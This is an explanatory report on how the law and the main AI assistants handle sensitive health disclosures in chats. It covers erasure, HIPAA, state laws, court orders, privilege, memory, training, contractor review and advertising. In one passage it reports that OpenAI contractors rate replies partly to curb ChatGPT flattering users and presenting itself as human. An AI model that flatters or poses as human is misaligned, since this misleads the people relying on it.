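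The answer determines how far the right to erasure reaches. Under Article 17, the woman can demand deletion if she withdraws her consent or if the company had no right to use her data. The company normally has a month to respond. The right clearly covers the chat log and the memory, including any memory the settings page doesn't show. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, so whether the company must also change the model depends on whether the weights contain her data. If they do, the company has to remove the data, a problem that unlearning has not solved. According to the Opinion, regulators can order a company that trained unlawfully to erase the data set or even the model.

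### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One clause would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Another would add an Article 9 exception for sensitive data left over in training sets, but neither clause is law.

National governments at first rejected the legitimate-interest clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (April 2026). On 21 October they accepted a version of it as part of the negotiating position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though Germany's objections included the lack of an impact assessment for the cookie rules.

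According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the October text would allow sensitive data in training sets only if the company did not set out to collect them. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's replies and away from third parties.

For the sertraline message, the most important question is whether private chats could qualify for the exception. An earlier draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), excluded sensitive data that people give to an AI system while it is in use. Under that wording, the company could not use the exception for her message as she typed it. It might argue that training on stored chats is a separate activity, and that any health facts its filters missed are incidental. That argument would be weak for an assistant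 whose maker invites health questions. About 21% of the conversations that Zaman and Hoque studied contained health information, which is hard to call incidental. A filter with no category for illness, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, would also be poor evidence that the company had tried to keep health data out.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much the legitimate-interest clause would change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting both clauses. *AI* (2026), from the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the legitimate-interest clause "digital expropriation" and argues that the safeguards the governments added, such as a right to object, already exist. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of their opinion, the EU's data protection bodies consider that clause unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts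 legitimate interest in some cases, but they welcome a limited exception for leftover sensitive data if lawmakers clarify its scope. A press release from the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, objects more strongly to the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data (2026). The governments dropped that plan.

They did accept a related rule on pseudonymised data, which has no direct identifiers but which someone with extra information could still link to a person. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them. The exemption would not cover contractors who handle data on a company's behalf, so the GDPR would still apply to someone reviewing the sertraline chat for the AI company. A separate firm that bought pseudonymised chats to train its own model might qualify. Pham and colleagues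 matched some anonymous chats to known users, which suggests that the AI company's own de-identified copies may remain personal data.

Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that members of the European Parliament proposed more than 1,500 amendments, and that the two lawmakers in charge disagree about whether to loosen the rules at all. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the governments only after that.

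Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a separate law on AI that received final approval in June 2026. The law lets companies process special category data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. A developer might use this to check whether a system treats people with depression unfairly, but it does not generally permit training on their chats.

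### Why HIPAA usually stops at the hospital door

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies according to who holds the information. Its privacy rule binds "covered entities", which are health plans, billing clearinghouses, and care providers that handle transactions such as insurance claims electronically. It also binds their "business associates", contractors that handle patient information for them.

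The woman's hospital therefore has to protect its record of her miscarriage and her prescription. When she types the same facts into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, HIPAA doesn't apply, because the AI company is working for her, not the hospital. Sending the hospital's record to the assistant doesn't change this, because HIPAA doesn't protect the copy in an app that the patient chose.

A hospital can extend HIPAA to an AI product by signing a business associate agreement with the product's supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these agreements for some business products, but not for personal accounts. If a nurse uses a covered product to summarise the woman's visit, the supplier may use the woman's information only as the agreement and the privacy rule allow. It generally could not train a general-purpose model on the visit without the woman's authorisation.

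The exception is de-identified data, which a supplier may use if the agreement permits de-identification. One approved method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all parts of dates except the year. It would delete only "March" from "I have been on sertraline since my miscarriage in March". Wen and Li's tests suggest that a longer text cleaned this way could still identify some patients.

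### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies outside HIPAA. It covers vendors of personal health records, which are electronic records of a person's health information that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for that person. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to clarify that it covers many health apps.

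An assistant connected to hospital records and Apple Health closely resembles a personal health record, the kind of product covered by the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. An ordinary chat log in which someone once mentioned sertraline is much less likely to qualify, and the boundary between the two is unsettled. If the rule applies, the company must notify users and the FTC of a breach, normally within 60 days. A breach can include the company's own unauthorised sharing. In 2023 the FTC took action under the rule against GoodRx, a drug discount service, for passing users' health information to advertising companies. Jazlan and Vekaria observed chatbot websites sending snippets of conversations to outside analytics tools. The companies that run those sites could face a similar claim if their products count as health records.

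The rule requires notice of a breach but doesn't limit training. The FTC's broader power over deceptive practices matters more for training, because it lets the agency hold a company to its promises. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. An AI company that promised not to train on health chats and then did so could face the same remedy, even if nobody could extract the chats from the model.

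### State laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, comes closest to the European approach. It covers information that a company can link to someone and that identifies their past, present or future health. It lists reproductive health and prescribed medicines, so both facts in the sertraline message qualify. It also covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. If an assistant worked out the miscarriage from questions about a cot and saved it as a memory, that memory would be health data in Washington too.

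A company needs consent to collect or use such data unless it needs them to provide something the person requested. Writing the letter to her manager fits that exception, but training a future model does not. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Memory is less clear, because a user who switched it on may have requested that the data be remembered. When a company deletes the data, it must also delete them from backups, which can take up to six months.

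The Act excludes properly de-identified data, so companies can argue that they may train on chats after removing names. That argument depends on whether anyone could reasonably link the remaining text to the person. Courts have had little chance to consider this question. The first lawsuit under the Act, filed in February 2025, accused Amazon of collecting location data through other companies' apps.

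OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, acknowledges that some information in its health feature may fall under Washington and Nevada law. It also states that OpenAI may use conversations referring to connected medical records to improve models if the user's settings allow it, a use it had previously ruled out.

Other states define health data differently, and the definition often depends on what the company does with the information. This table shows how seven laws would apply to the woman's message if she lived in each state in turn.

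| State | Does the law cover her message? | What limits training? | Can she sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Yes | Separate consent | Yes, if she lost money or property |
| Nevada | If the company uses it to identify her health status | Consent | No |
| Virginia (2025) | The miscarriage, but probably not sertraline alone | Consent to obtain or disclose the information, with no separate rule on later use | Yes |
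| Connecticut (amended 2025) | Yes | Consent, and since July 2026 the company must disclose whether it trains language models on personal data | No |
| Maryland | If the company uses it to identify her health status | Use must be strictly necessary for the service she requested | No |
| California | If the company analyses it to learn about her health | She can limit some uses, but training is allowed by default | Only after certain data breaches |
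| Utah (2025) | Only if the assistant counts as a mental health chatbot | Bans most selling or sharing of what users type, but not the company's own training | No |

Maryland's law could be the strictest on training, because it requires use to be strictly necessary even when the user consents. But an AI company could argue that it never uses the chat to identify anyone's health, and so doesn't hold health data. That defence would fail in the EU, where *Meta Platforms* made the company's intention irrelevant. California has a similar gap, since users' right to limit the use of sensitive data doesn't cover data that a company handles without trying to infer anything about them. However, since January 2025 California's definition of personal information has included AI systems that are capable of outputting it, whereas Europe decides case by case whether an AI model counts as personal data.

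New York's legislature approved a stricter law, the Health Information Privacy Act, in January 2025. It would have made companies wait at least 24 hours after someone first used a service before asking for permission to use health data beyond what the service required. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025, after businesses objected to its breadth.

### When a court wants the chats

Privacy laws restrict what a company does with data for its own purposes, but they make exceptions for legal proceedings. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data needed for legal claims, and HIPAA lets hospitals disclose records under a court order. HIPAA's regulators added special protection for reproductive health records in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck most of it down in June 2025.

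A court order can override a company's promise to delete chats. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and feared that users were deleting it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order covered ordinary users' deleted chats but not those of business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. If a woman had deleted the sertraline conversation that summer, it would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

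OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifiers removed. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in November 2025, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. He reasoned in part that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

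The publishers' lawyers have to keep the sample confidential and are interested in news articles, but a random sample of that size still includes many private matters. In Zaman and Hoque's data, 1.7% of conversations concerned mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or drug use. At that rate, the 20 million would include about 340,000 such conversations, although the two groups of users may differ.

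For most people, a more direct risk is that someone will seek their chats in particular. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that a growing number of Americans have had chats made public this way. *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026) describes chatbot records as an emerging form of evidence in civil cases. If the woman sued her employer for discrimination and claimed emotional distress, the employer's lawyers could ask her to hand over relevant conversations, including the one about sertraline.

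Police can ask the company for a user's chats. Under the Stored Communications Act, email and storage providers generally may not give the content of messages to private parties, but must give it to police who have a warrant. Congress passed the law in 1986, before chatbots existed, and how far it covers them is still unsettled. The question is serious for people who tell a chatbot about a pregnancy loss. In a 2022 Nebraska case, police used a warrant to obtain a mother and daughter's private Facebook messages from Meta, and used them in a prosecution over an illegal abortion.

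### The Heppner ruling

Some communications are privileged, which means a court cannot normally force anyone to reveal them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled on notes that Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with securities fraud, had made with Claude about his defence. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) outlines the case. Heppner had lawyers but used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff held that the notes were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner was not using it to get legal advice from his lawyers. He also held that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to authorities. The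 notes were not protected as work product either, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work.

Other courts have reached different results. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer, because she had prepared it for her own case. A Texas court also recognised a privilege for ChatGPT consultations in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper *Globes*. The outcomes depended on who was preparing for litigation and why, so these cases don't directly contradict Rakoff on every point. All of them concern legal work, and none gives the sertraline message the protection it would have in a therapist's notes.

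### What this means for logs and memories

A company can't hand over text it no longer has, so short retention is the most reliable protection against a court order. But once a company expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence, and a court can order it to keep much more, as Wang did. Users have the same duty, so if the woman is planning to sue her employer, the court could penalise her for deleting the conversation.

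A memory can outlast the chat it came from, and a lawyer can search a list of memories much more easily than a thousand conversations. Memories can also be wrong, like some of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected. A lawyer could present a mistaken inference about depression as something the woman had said about herself. A product could reduce that risk by keeping the source and date of each memory, but a court could order the disclosure of those details too.

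Trained weights are a poor target by comparison, because prompting the model would rarely recover one woman's message. The copies of chats that companies store for training are easier to search. A company that trains on chats without using them for memory therefore avoids compelled disclosure only if it also deletes the training copies.

### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in July 2025 that people should have the same legal confidentiality with an AI as with a therapist, doctor or lawyer. No federal statute provides that confidentiality. Courts can recognise new privileges under the federal rules of evidence as circumstances change, and the Supreme Court did so for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

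The justices in *Jaffee* reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that a privilege would deprive courts of little evidence because many patients wouldn't confide in a therapist without one. The argument about trust applies well to someone who tells an assistant about a miscarriage because she can't afford a counsellor. The argument about evidence is harder to apply. Hundreds of millions of people already ask assistants about their health without any privilege, so creating one would deprive courts of evidence that already exists.

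Supporters can reply that people speak freely because they misunderstand the risk. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to censor themselves and others to reveal too much. If news of court cases spreads, more users may censor themselves, and a woman who is afraid to mention that she takes sertraline may get unsafe advice about St John's wort.

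A broad privilege would cause serious problems. Chat logs can be evidence that someone planned a crime, or that an assistant encouraged a user to harm himself. Families who sue AI companies over suicides depend on such logs. If the company controlled the privilege, it could hide evidence of its own failures. Therapists also accept duties in return for confidentiality, and AI companies have no comparable obligations. Therapists need licences, answer to professional boards, and in many states must act when a patient threatens someone.

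Privilege is also in tension with training. It would be odd for a company to tell a court that a conversation is too confidential to disclose while its engineers use it to build products and its contractors read it. Rakoff counted Anthropic's right to train on and disclose conversations against Heppner's claim of confidentiality. A company that gave up those rights would remove one of his three reasons for rejecting privilege, but it would not change another, that Claude is not a lawyer.

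The strongest version of the proposal is narrow. It would protect conversations in which someone seeks help with their health, and the protection would belong to the user, not the company, with the same exceptions that apply to therapists. It would apply only if the company doesn't train on the conversation and lets staff read it only in emergencies. Judges would still have to decide which conversations qualify, which would be difficult when a message asks for a letter to a manager and mentions a miscarriage in passing. People may not rely on a protection whose limits they can't predict.

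Christakis proposes a technical alternative to a privilege called Sealed Mode, a separate setting for sensitive subjects with no training or advertising, short retention and encryption that restricts the company's own access. It needs no new law and would work in countries whose courts reject a privilege. But if the encryption still let the company read the conversations, a court could order it to save and produce them.

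## What do the main assistants do with sensitive disclosures today?

In most of the United States, the law lets a company decide what to do with a private chat as long as it keeps its own promises. What happens to the sertraline message therefore depends on which assistant the woman uses and on settings she may never have opened. By default in late 2026, ChatGPT can remember the miscarriage and the medicine, and OpenAI can train on the conversation. Anthropic can also train on a conversation with Claude by default, but Claude won't remember either fact unless she turns on a separate setting.

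### The standard settings

This table gives the rules for personal accounts with three assistants. ChatGPT's date from October and November 2026, Claude's from August 2026 and Gemini's from January 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On unless the user opts out | On unless the user opts out | On unless the user opts out |
| Memory | On for most users | On | On |
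| Health and similar topics | ChatGPT can remember them | Claude doesn't save them unless the user allows it | Gemini should not make unprompted assumptions about them |
| Chat log | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to five years for training copies | 18 months, or up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
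| Advertising | On the Free and Go plans | None | None in the Gemini app |

The next table shows how five other assistants handled sensitive disclosures at the end of 2025. Companies revise their rules often, so some may have changed since. In January 2026, for example, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power a new version of Siri.

| Assistant | Training on chats | Memory across chats | Chat log | Advertising |
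|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | On, with no general opt-out in the United States | On where available | No fixed limit | Meta uses chats to choose ads, with exceptions for some topics |
| Microsoft Copilot | On in many countries, with an opt-out | On | 18 months | Ads appear in the product |
| Grok (xAI) | On, with an opt-out | On outside Europe | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Planned |
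| DeepSeek | On, with an opt-out | None | As long as the account exists | None |
| Siri (Apple) | Off | None | Up to six months under a random identifier | None |

Unlike the other companies, Apple says that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or their interactions with its products. In April 2025 its researchers described a way to improve features such as email summaries without collecting users' emails. Apple writes a large set of invented emails and sends numerical representations of them to the devices of people who have agreed to share usage data. Each device picks the invented email closest to a few real ones and reports its choice with random noise added. Apple learns which invented emails are most realistic overall, but not what any one person has received. This method uses noisy counts in a real product, although summarizing emails is a much narrower task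 than advising someone with depression.

### How training by default became normal

In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. The policies allowed training on health information and other sensitive material that users typed or uploaded. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training. King and colleagues relied on published documents, which were often vague, so they could report what the policies allowed but not what the companies did with any particular chat.

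Anthropic joined the others only recently. Until August 2025 it trained on ordinary consumer chats only if the user sent feedback or its systems flagged the chat for a safety review. It then asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to on, and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. Leaving the switch on also extended data retention from 30 days to five years. Anthropic argued that it needs to keep data for years because models take a long time to develop. If the woman leaves the switch on, types the sertraline message in December 2026 and doesn't delete it, a de-identified copy could remain in Anthropic's training store until December 2031.

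Most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default in September 2026, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026).

OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces unless the customer agrees. Personal accounts have the opposite default, including those on the paid Plus and Pro plans. A hospital that buys ChatGPT therefore has its content excluded from training automatically, while its patients have to opt out in their own settings.

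### Claude's setting for sensitive topics

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had moved most users to a rebuilt memory system that treats sensitive topics separately. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves everyday facts by default, such as the user's job, current projects and the people in their life. It saves information about topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity only if the user turns on "Include sensitive topics in memory".

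The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn the setting on. Claude then saves sensitive topics from then on, but not from earlier chats, and shows another notice each time it saves one. An older version of the mobile app can't display these notices, so Claude saves nothing sensitive there. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude deletes the sensitive memories it has saved.

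Even on request, Claude never saves some kinds of information, including government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Any of these could do serious damage if someone else obtained it. The drawback is that a refugee who uses Claude for help with official letters has to explain her immigration status every time.

Under the default setting, Claude would remember that the woman in the example has a manager and wants Fridays off, but not why. That is enough for the next letter to her manager, but Claude couldn't warn her about St John's wort two months later unless she mentioned sertraline again. The help page describes a single switch for all sensitive topics, including health. A user who wants Claude to remember a penicillin allergy therefore has to allow every other sensitive topic too, and can't include medicines but leave out pregnancy.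 Several of the disabled people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed made distinctions like that.

The list of sensitive topics does not mention money. Claude stored every financial fact in Jarin and colleagues' tests, but they ran the tests in June and July 2026, and the results may not apply to the rebuilt memory. The new rules clearly exclude a bank account number, but it is unclear whether they exclude the fact that someone owes €30,000.

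Claude's ability to search past conversations, which is on by default on paid plans, also weakens the protection. The setting for sensitive topics controls what Claude saves to memory, but the sertraline message stays in the chat history, where a search can find it. Anthropic describes these searches as responses to a request, such as "What did we discuss about my job?" This makes an unwelcome reminder less likely, although an honest answer to that question would include the reason for the Fridays.

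The other weakness is that deleting a conversation no longer deletes what Anthropic's memory feature saved from it. The older version summarised a user's chats once a day, and deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary. The rebuilt version saves individual topics, which the user has to delete separately, as in ChatGPT. Individual topics are easier to read and correct than a summary, but someone used to the old system could easily believe that deleting the chat was enough.

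The setting does not control training. Claude must ask the user before it remembers the miscarriage, but Anthropic can train models on the same conversation unless she has opted out. Anthropic said in 2025 that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data before training, but it gave no error rates. Filters of this kind are much better at catching names than subjects such as miscarriage.

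Google took a different approach in January 2026, when it let users connect Gemini to their Gmail, photos and other Google services. It said that Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them if the user asks. This rule limits when Gemini raises a fact but doesn't restrict what Google stores. The model can still use its knowledge of the medicine to give a safety warning, but it must judge each situation correctly, which models often failed to do in the tests of remembered facts.

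### What OpenAI has promised about memory

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it was working to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Its documentation repeated the promise when Dash and colleagues studied the feature, but they found that ChatGPT often stored health facts anyway.

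By October 2026 OpenAI had dropped that promise from its memory page. It told users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it, and advised those who don't want this to start a temporary chat without personalization. The new wording matches the evidence better, since ChatGPT recalled most of the health facts in Jarin and colleagues' tests. But the user now has to notice, before she types, that a letter about Fridays off will involve her health.

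OpenAI's old promise suited the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory, which was a list of facts. The model added each fact individually, so engineers could train it not to add a diagnosis. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all past chats for paying users, and in June it gave free users a lighter version. With access to past chats, ChatGPT can mention that a user takes sertraline without first saving it as a separate fact. To keep the old promise, OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from using health details in past chats, which is harder than stopping it from adding them to a list.

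Memory can now also draw on files and connected services such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and country. A clinic's appointment email could reveal a fact that the user never told ChatGPT. Turning memory off stops ordinary personalization, but OpenAI still makes limited use of past context in rare, high-risk situations, which it does not list on the memory page. A plausible case is a user whose earlier messages suggested she might harm herself.

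While the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI can use both a user's chats and the information ChatGPT remembers about them to improve its models. It said the same about memories in 2024. So if ChatGPT saves a note about a user's sertraline, both the note and the conversation it came from can become training data.

OpenAI is more cautious with hospitals than with individual users. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, it turns the improved memory off by default and tells customers not to enter protected patient information while using it, because its HIPAA agreements do not cover the feature. Patients who enter the same information in their personal accounts get the improved memory without that warning.

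### ChatGPT's health features

OpenAI changed its rules for health conversations several times in 2026. The table shows the changes for people who connected medical records or Apple Health data.

| Date | Where ChatGPT could use the connected data | Could OpenAI train on conversations that used it? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Only in a separate Health space | No |
| July | In any chat, asking permission first by default | No, whatever the user's settings |
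| September | In any chat, with a looser default for new connections | No, whatever the user's settings |
| 19 November | In any chat | Yes, if the user's training setting is on |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the first version as a separate space with its own memory, chats and files. ChatGPT could bring facts from ordinary chats into the Health space, but could not bring anything from the Health space into ordinary chats. If the woman had discussed sertraline there, ChatGPT could not have brought it up while she was planning a holiday. OpenAI did not train on any conversation in the space, whether or not the user had connected records. It offered the space to a small group of early users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

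OpenAI said several times on a June help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, that it did not train on Health conversations. In one answer, about HIPAA, it added "by default", which left room for exceptions.

Privacy advocates immediately objected that the protection depended only on OpenAI's promises. In *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (EPIC, 2026), Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned that the company could change its terms at any time.

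The separation failed for a simpler reason. People with access to the Health space still had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, where the ordinary rules for memory and training applied. For example, an allergy might come up while they were planning meals. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to suggest moving to the Health space when someone asked a health question, but this evidently didn't persuade most people. The sertraline message shows why, since someone writing to her manager thinks she is working on a letter, not asking a health question.

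In July OpenAI let users draw on their connected records in any conversation. Protection now depended on whether the conversation used connected data, rather than on where the user was typing. This rule is easy to apply in software, because the company knows when ChatGPT has opened a medical record and doesn't need a classifier to recognise the subject. OpenAI promised not to train on such conversations or use them to target ads, whatever the user's general settings.

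The redesign also removed a protection for users with no connected records. They could previously discuss their health in the separate space without contributing to training, but after July their ordinary training settings applied to those conversations. People who had used the old space kept their earlier chats in a Health project with its own memory, while new users had to create a similar project themselves. Such a project keeps its memories separate from other chats but doesn't change whether its chats are used for training.

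Conversations that use connected records can now create ordinary memories. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not create memories directly from the synced records. But if ChatGPT reads "sertraline" in a record and the woman discusses it in the chat, the conversation can create a memory that ChatGPT can use in her other chats.

From July, ChatGPT asked before using connected health data unless the user had chosen to always allow it. OpenAI loosened this rule in September. New connections now follow the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. The menu also has a stricter option called "Allow read actions", so by default ChatGPT presumably no longer asks before reading a record. It still runs extra checks before sending health information to another service, and may ask for confirmation.

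In early November, OpenAI's help page still repeated the July promise not to train on conversations that use connected records. On 19 November, OpenAI updated its Health Privacy Notice. It still rules out training on the synced data itself, but may now train on conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from them, if the user's settings allow training. Its stated aim is to make ChatGPT a better health assistant. OpenAI also rules out using synced data to target ads, but no longer promises this for the conversations.

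In practice, a conversation about a record differs little from the record itself. If the woman asks what her latest blood test means, ChatGPT reads the result from her connected record and repeats it in the reply. OpenAI can't train on the record, but it can train on the reply, which contains the same number and explains what it suggests about her health.

This could recreate the condition in which Schwarzschild and colleagues' model memorized the most. If OpenAI removed the record from a training example to keep its promise but left the reply untouched, the model would have to predict a blood result that appeared nowhere else in the example. The result would still have to recur in the training data, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the notice how it prepares these conversations. OpenAI could avoid the problem by removing the same facts from the reply.

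The November change came ten months after Geoghegan's warning and largely confirmed it. Users can refuse, because the ordinary training setting now controls these conversations, and those who had already turned training off are unaffected. But someone who connected her records in August because OpenAI had promised not to train on those chats would have to learn of the change and opt out. The notice doesn't specify whether the new rule covers conversations from before 19 November. The Federal Trade Commission warned companies in 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data they already hold could be unfair or deceptive.

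### The people who read the chats

Training on conversations usually involves people as well as software. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked internal documents and prompts, reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, partly to train it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They can see whole conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information.

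The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before the conversations reach them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. One person who works with the prompts didn't think users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing their chats. OpenAI mentions human review in its help pages, but few users are likely to have read them.

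OpenAI's admission fits what is known about filters. Even if a tool like its own Privacy Filter worked perfectly on the sertraline conversation, a contractor would still read that someone had lost a pregnancy and was taking an antidepressant. The contractor would not know who she was unless the rest of the conversation identified her.

For a woman worried that a stranger might read her message, contractor review is a more realistic concern than extraction, because a contractor opens the conversation directly. Exposure is still limited, because contractors work under confidentiality rules and their review doesn't make the message public. Turning off the training setting also offers some protection by keeping chats out of model improvement, but they can still be reviewed for other purposes such as safety.

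Human readers also do useful work, since they can mark down a reply that pleases the user but encourages a dangerous fast.

### Advertising

Advertising gives a company a reason to learn about its users beyond improving its answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. It said that ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It matched ads to the current conversation and, for users who left ad personalization on, to their past chats and how they had responded to earlier ads.

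The rule about sensitive subjects governs where an ad appears, so the woman would see no ad beside a conversation about miscarriage. OpenAI's public description of the test was less clear about whether that conversation could affect the ads beside a later one about holidays. A user can rule this out by turning personalization off or by paying for Plus or Pro, which carry no ads.

OpenAI has since expanded the data it exchanges with advertisers. According to Paubox's *OpenAI ad policy update puts healthcare AI governance back in focus*, a policy update on 30 April allowed the company to receive information from advertisers, including what Free and Go users had bought from them. OpenAI says it does not share conversations, memories or personal details with advertisers. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, which summarises a later version that took effect on 10 September, describes sharing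 data with selected marketing partners for advertising based on people's activity across different services. OpenAI could do this without sharing chats, for example by passing on identifiers that let a partner recognise a user elsewhere, but the partner would still learn that the person uses ChatGPT.

Meta goes further and, since 16 December 2025, has used conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. At launch, this did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees ads for boots. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but Meta offered no way to opt out of this use except by not talking to Meta AI.

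Meta says it does not choose ads using conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, race or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list closely follows the GDPR's special categories and, like them, omits debt. The exclusion also depends on software recognising the subject. "I have been on sertraline since my miscarriage" is clearly about health, but "Which cot is best for a small bedroom?" looks like a shopping question. A woman who asked it in February could still see ads for cots after losing the pregnancy in March.

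Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads, partly because many conversations with it are sensitive or deeply personal. It promised to explain its reasons if it reconsidered. Like OpenAI's promise about health records, this is a policy that the company can change.

### Temporary chats and work accounts

All three companies in the first table let a user hold a conversation that stays out of her history, memory and training. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, a temporary chat neither used memories nor created them. As of late 2026, the user chooses whether a temporary chat may use her existing memories. If she allows it, ChatGPT could mention the sertraline there, though it will save nothing new. She can't change the choice once the chat has begun. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and follows her normal settings for memory and training.

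ChatGPT also has locked chats, which are easy to confuse with temporary ones. Messages that a user sends while a chat is locked do not affect her other conversations. But ChatGPT can still use her ordinary memories in a locked chat, and it keeps anything it remembered from the chat before she locked it. If she permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT can use the whole conversation for memory.

On a work account, an employer may be able to read an employee's temporary chats. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, incognito chats do not appear in the employee's chat history, but Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days and includes them in the data that the organisation's owners can export. If the woman wrote her letter in an incognito chat on her employer's Claude account, her employer could read the conversation even though she could no longer see it.

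## What would make a user's consent meaningful?

Companies can point to their settings as evidence that users agreed to what happens to their chats, but this evidence is meaningful only if users know the settings exist, understand what they do and can refuse without losing much. Surveys suggest that many users don't know about the settings, and some companies make users give something up if they refuse.

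### What users expect

Consumer Reports surveyed 2,070 American adults for its *American Experiences Survey* in November 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. Of these, 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information. A third would accept storage as part of a user profile, which is close to what memory now does, and 29% would accept the use of the information in training. Only 5% would let a company sell or share it for uses that affect them, such as targeted advertising.

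People confide in chatbots anyway. Yam reports that 34% of American adults used them for health in June 2026. Of these, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable and 26% not comfortable. Someone may be happy to tell an assistant about her miscarriage and still not want its maker to keep a record, so these answers are consistent with the older ones.

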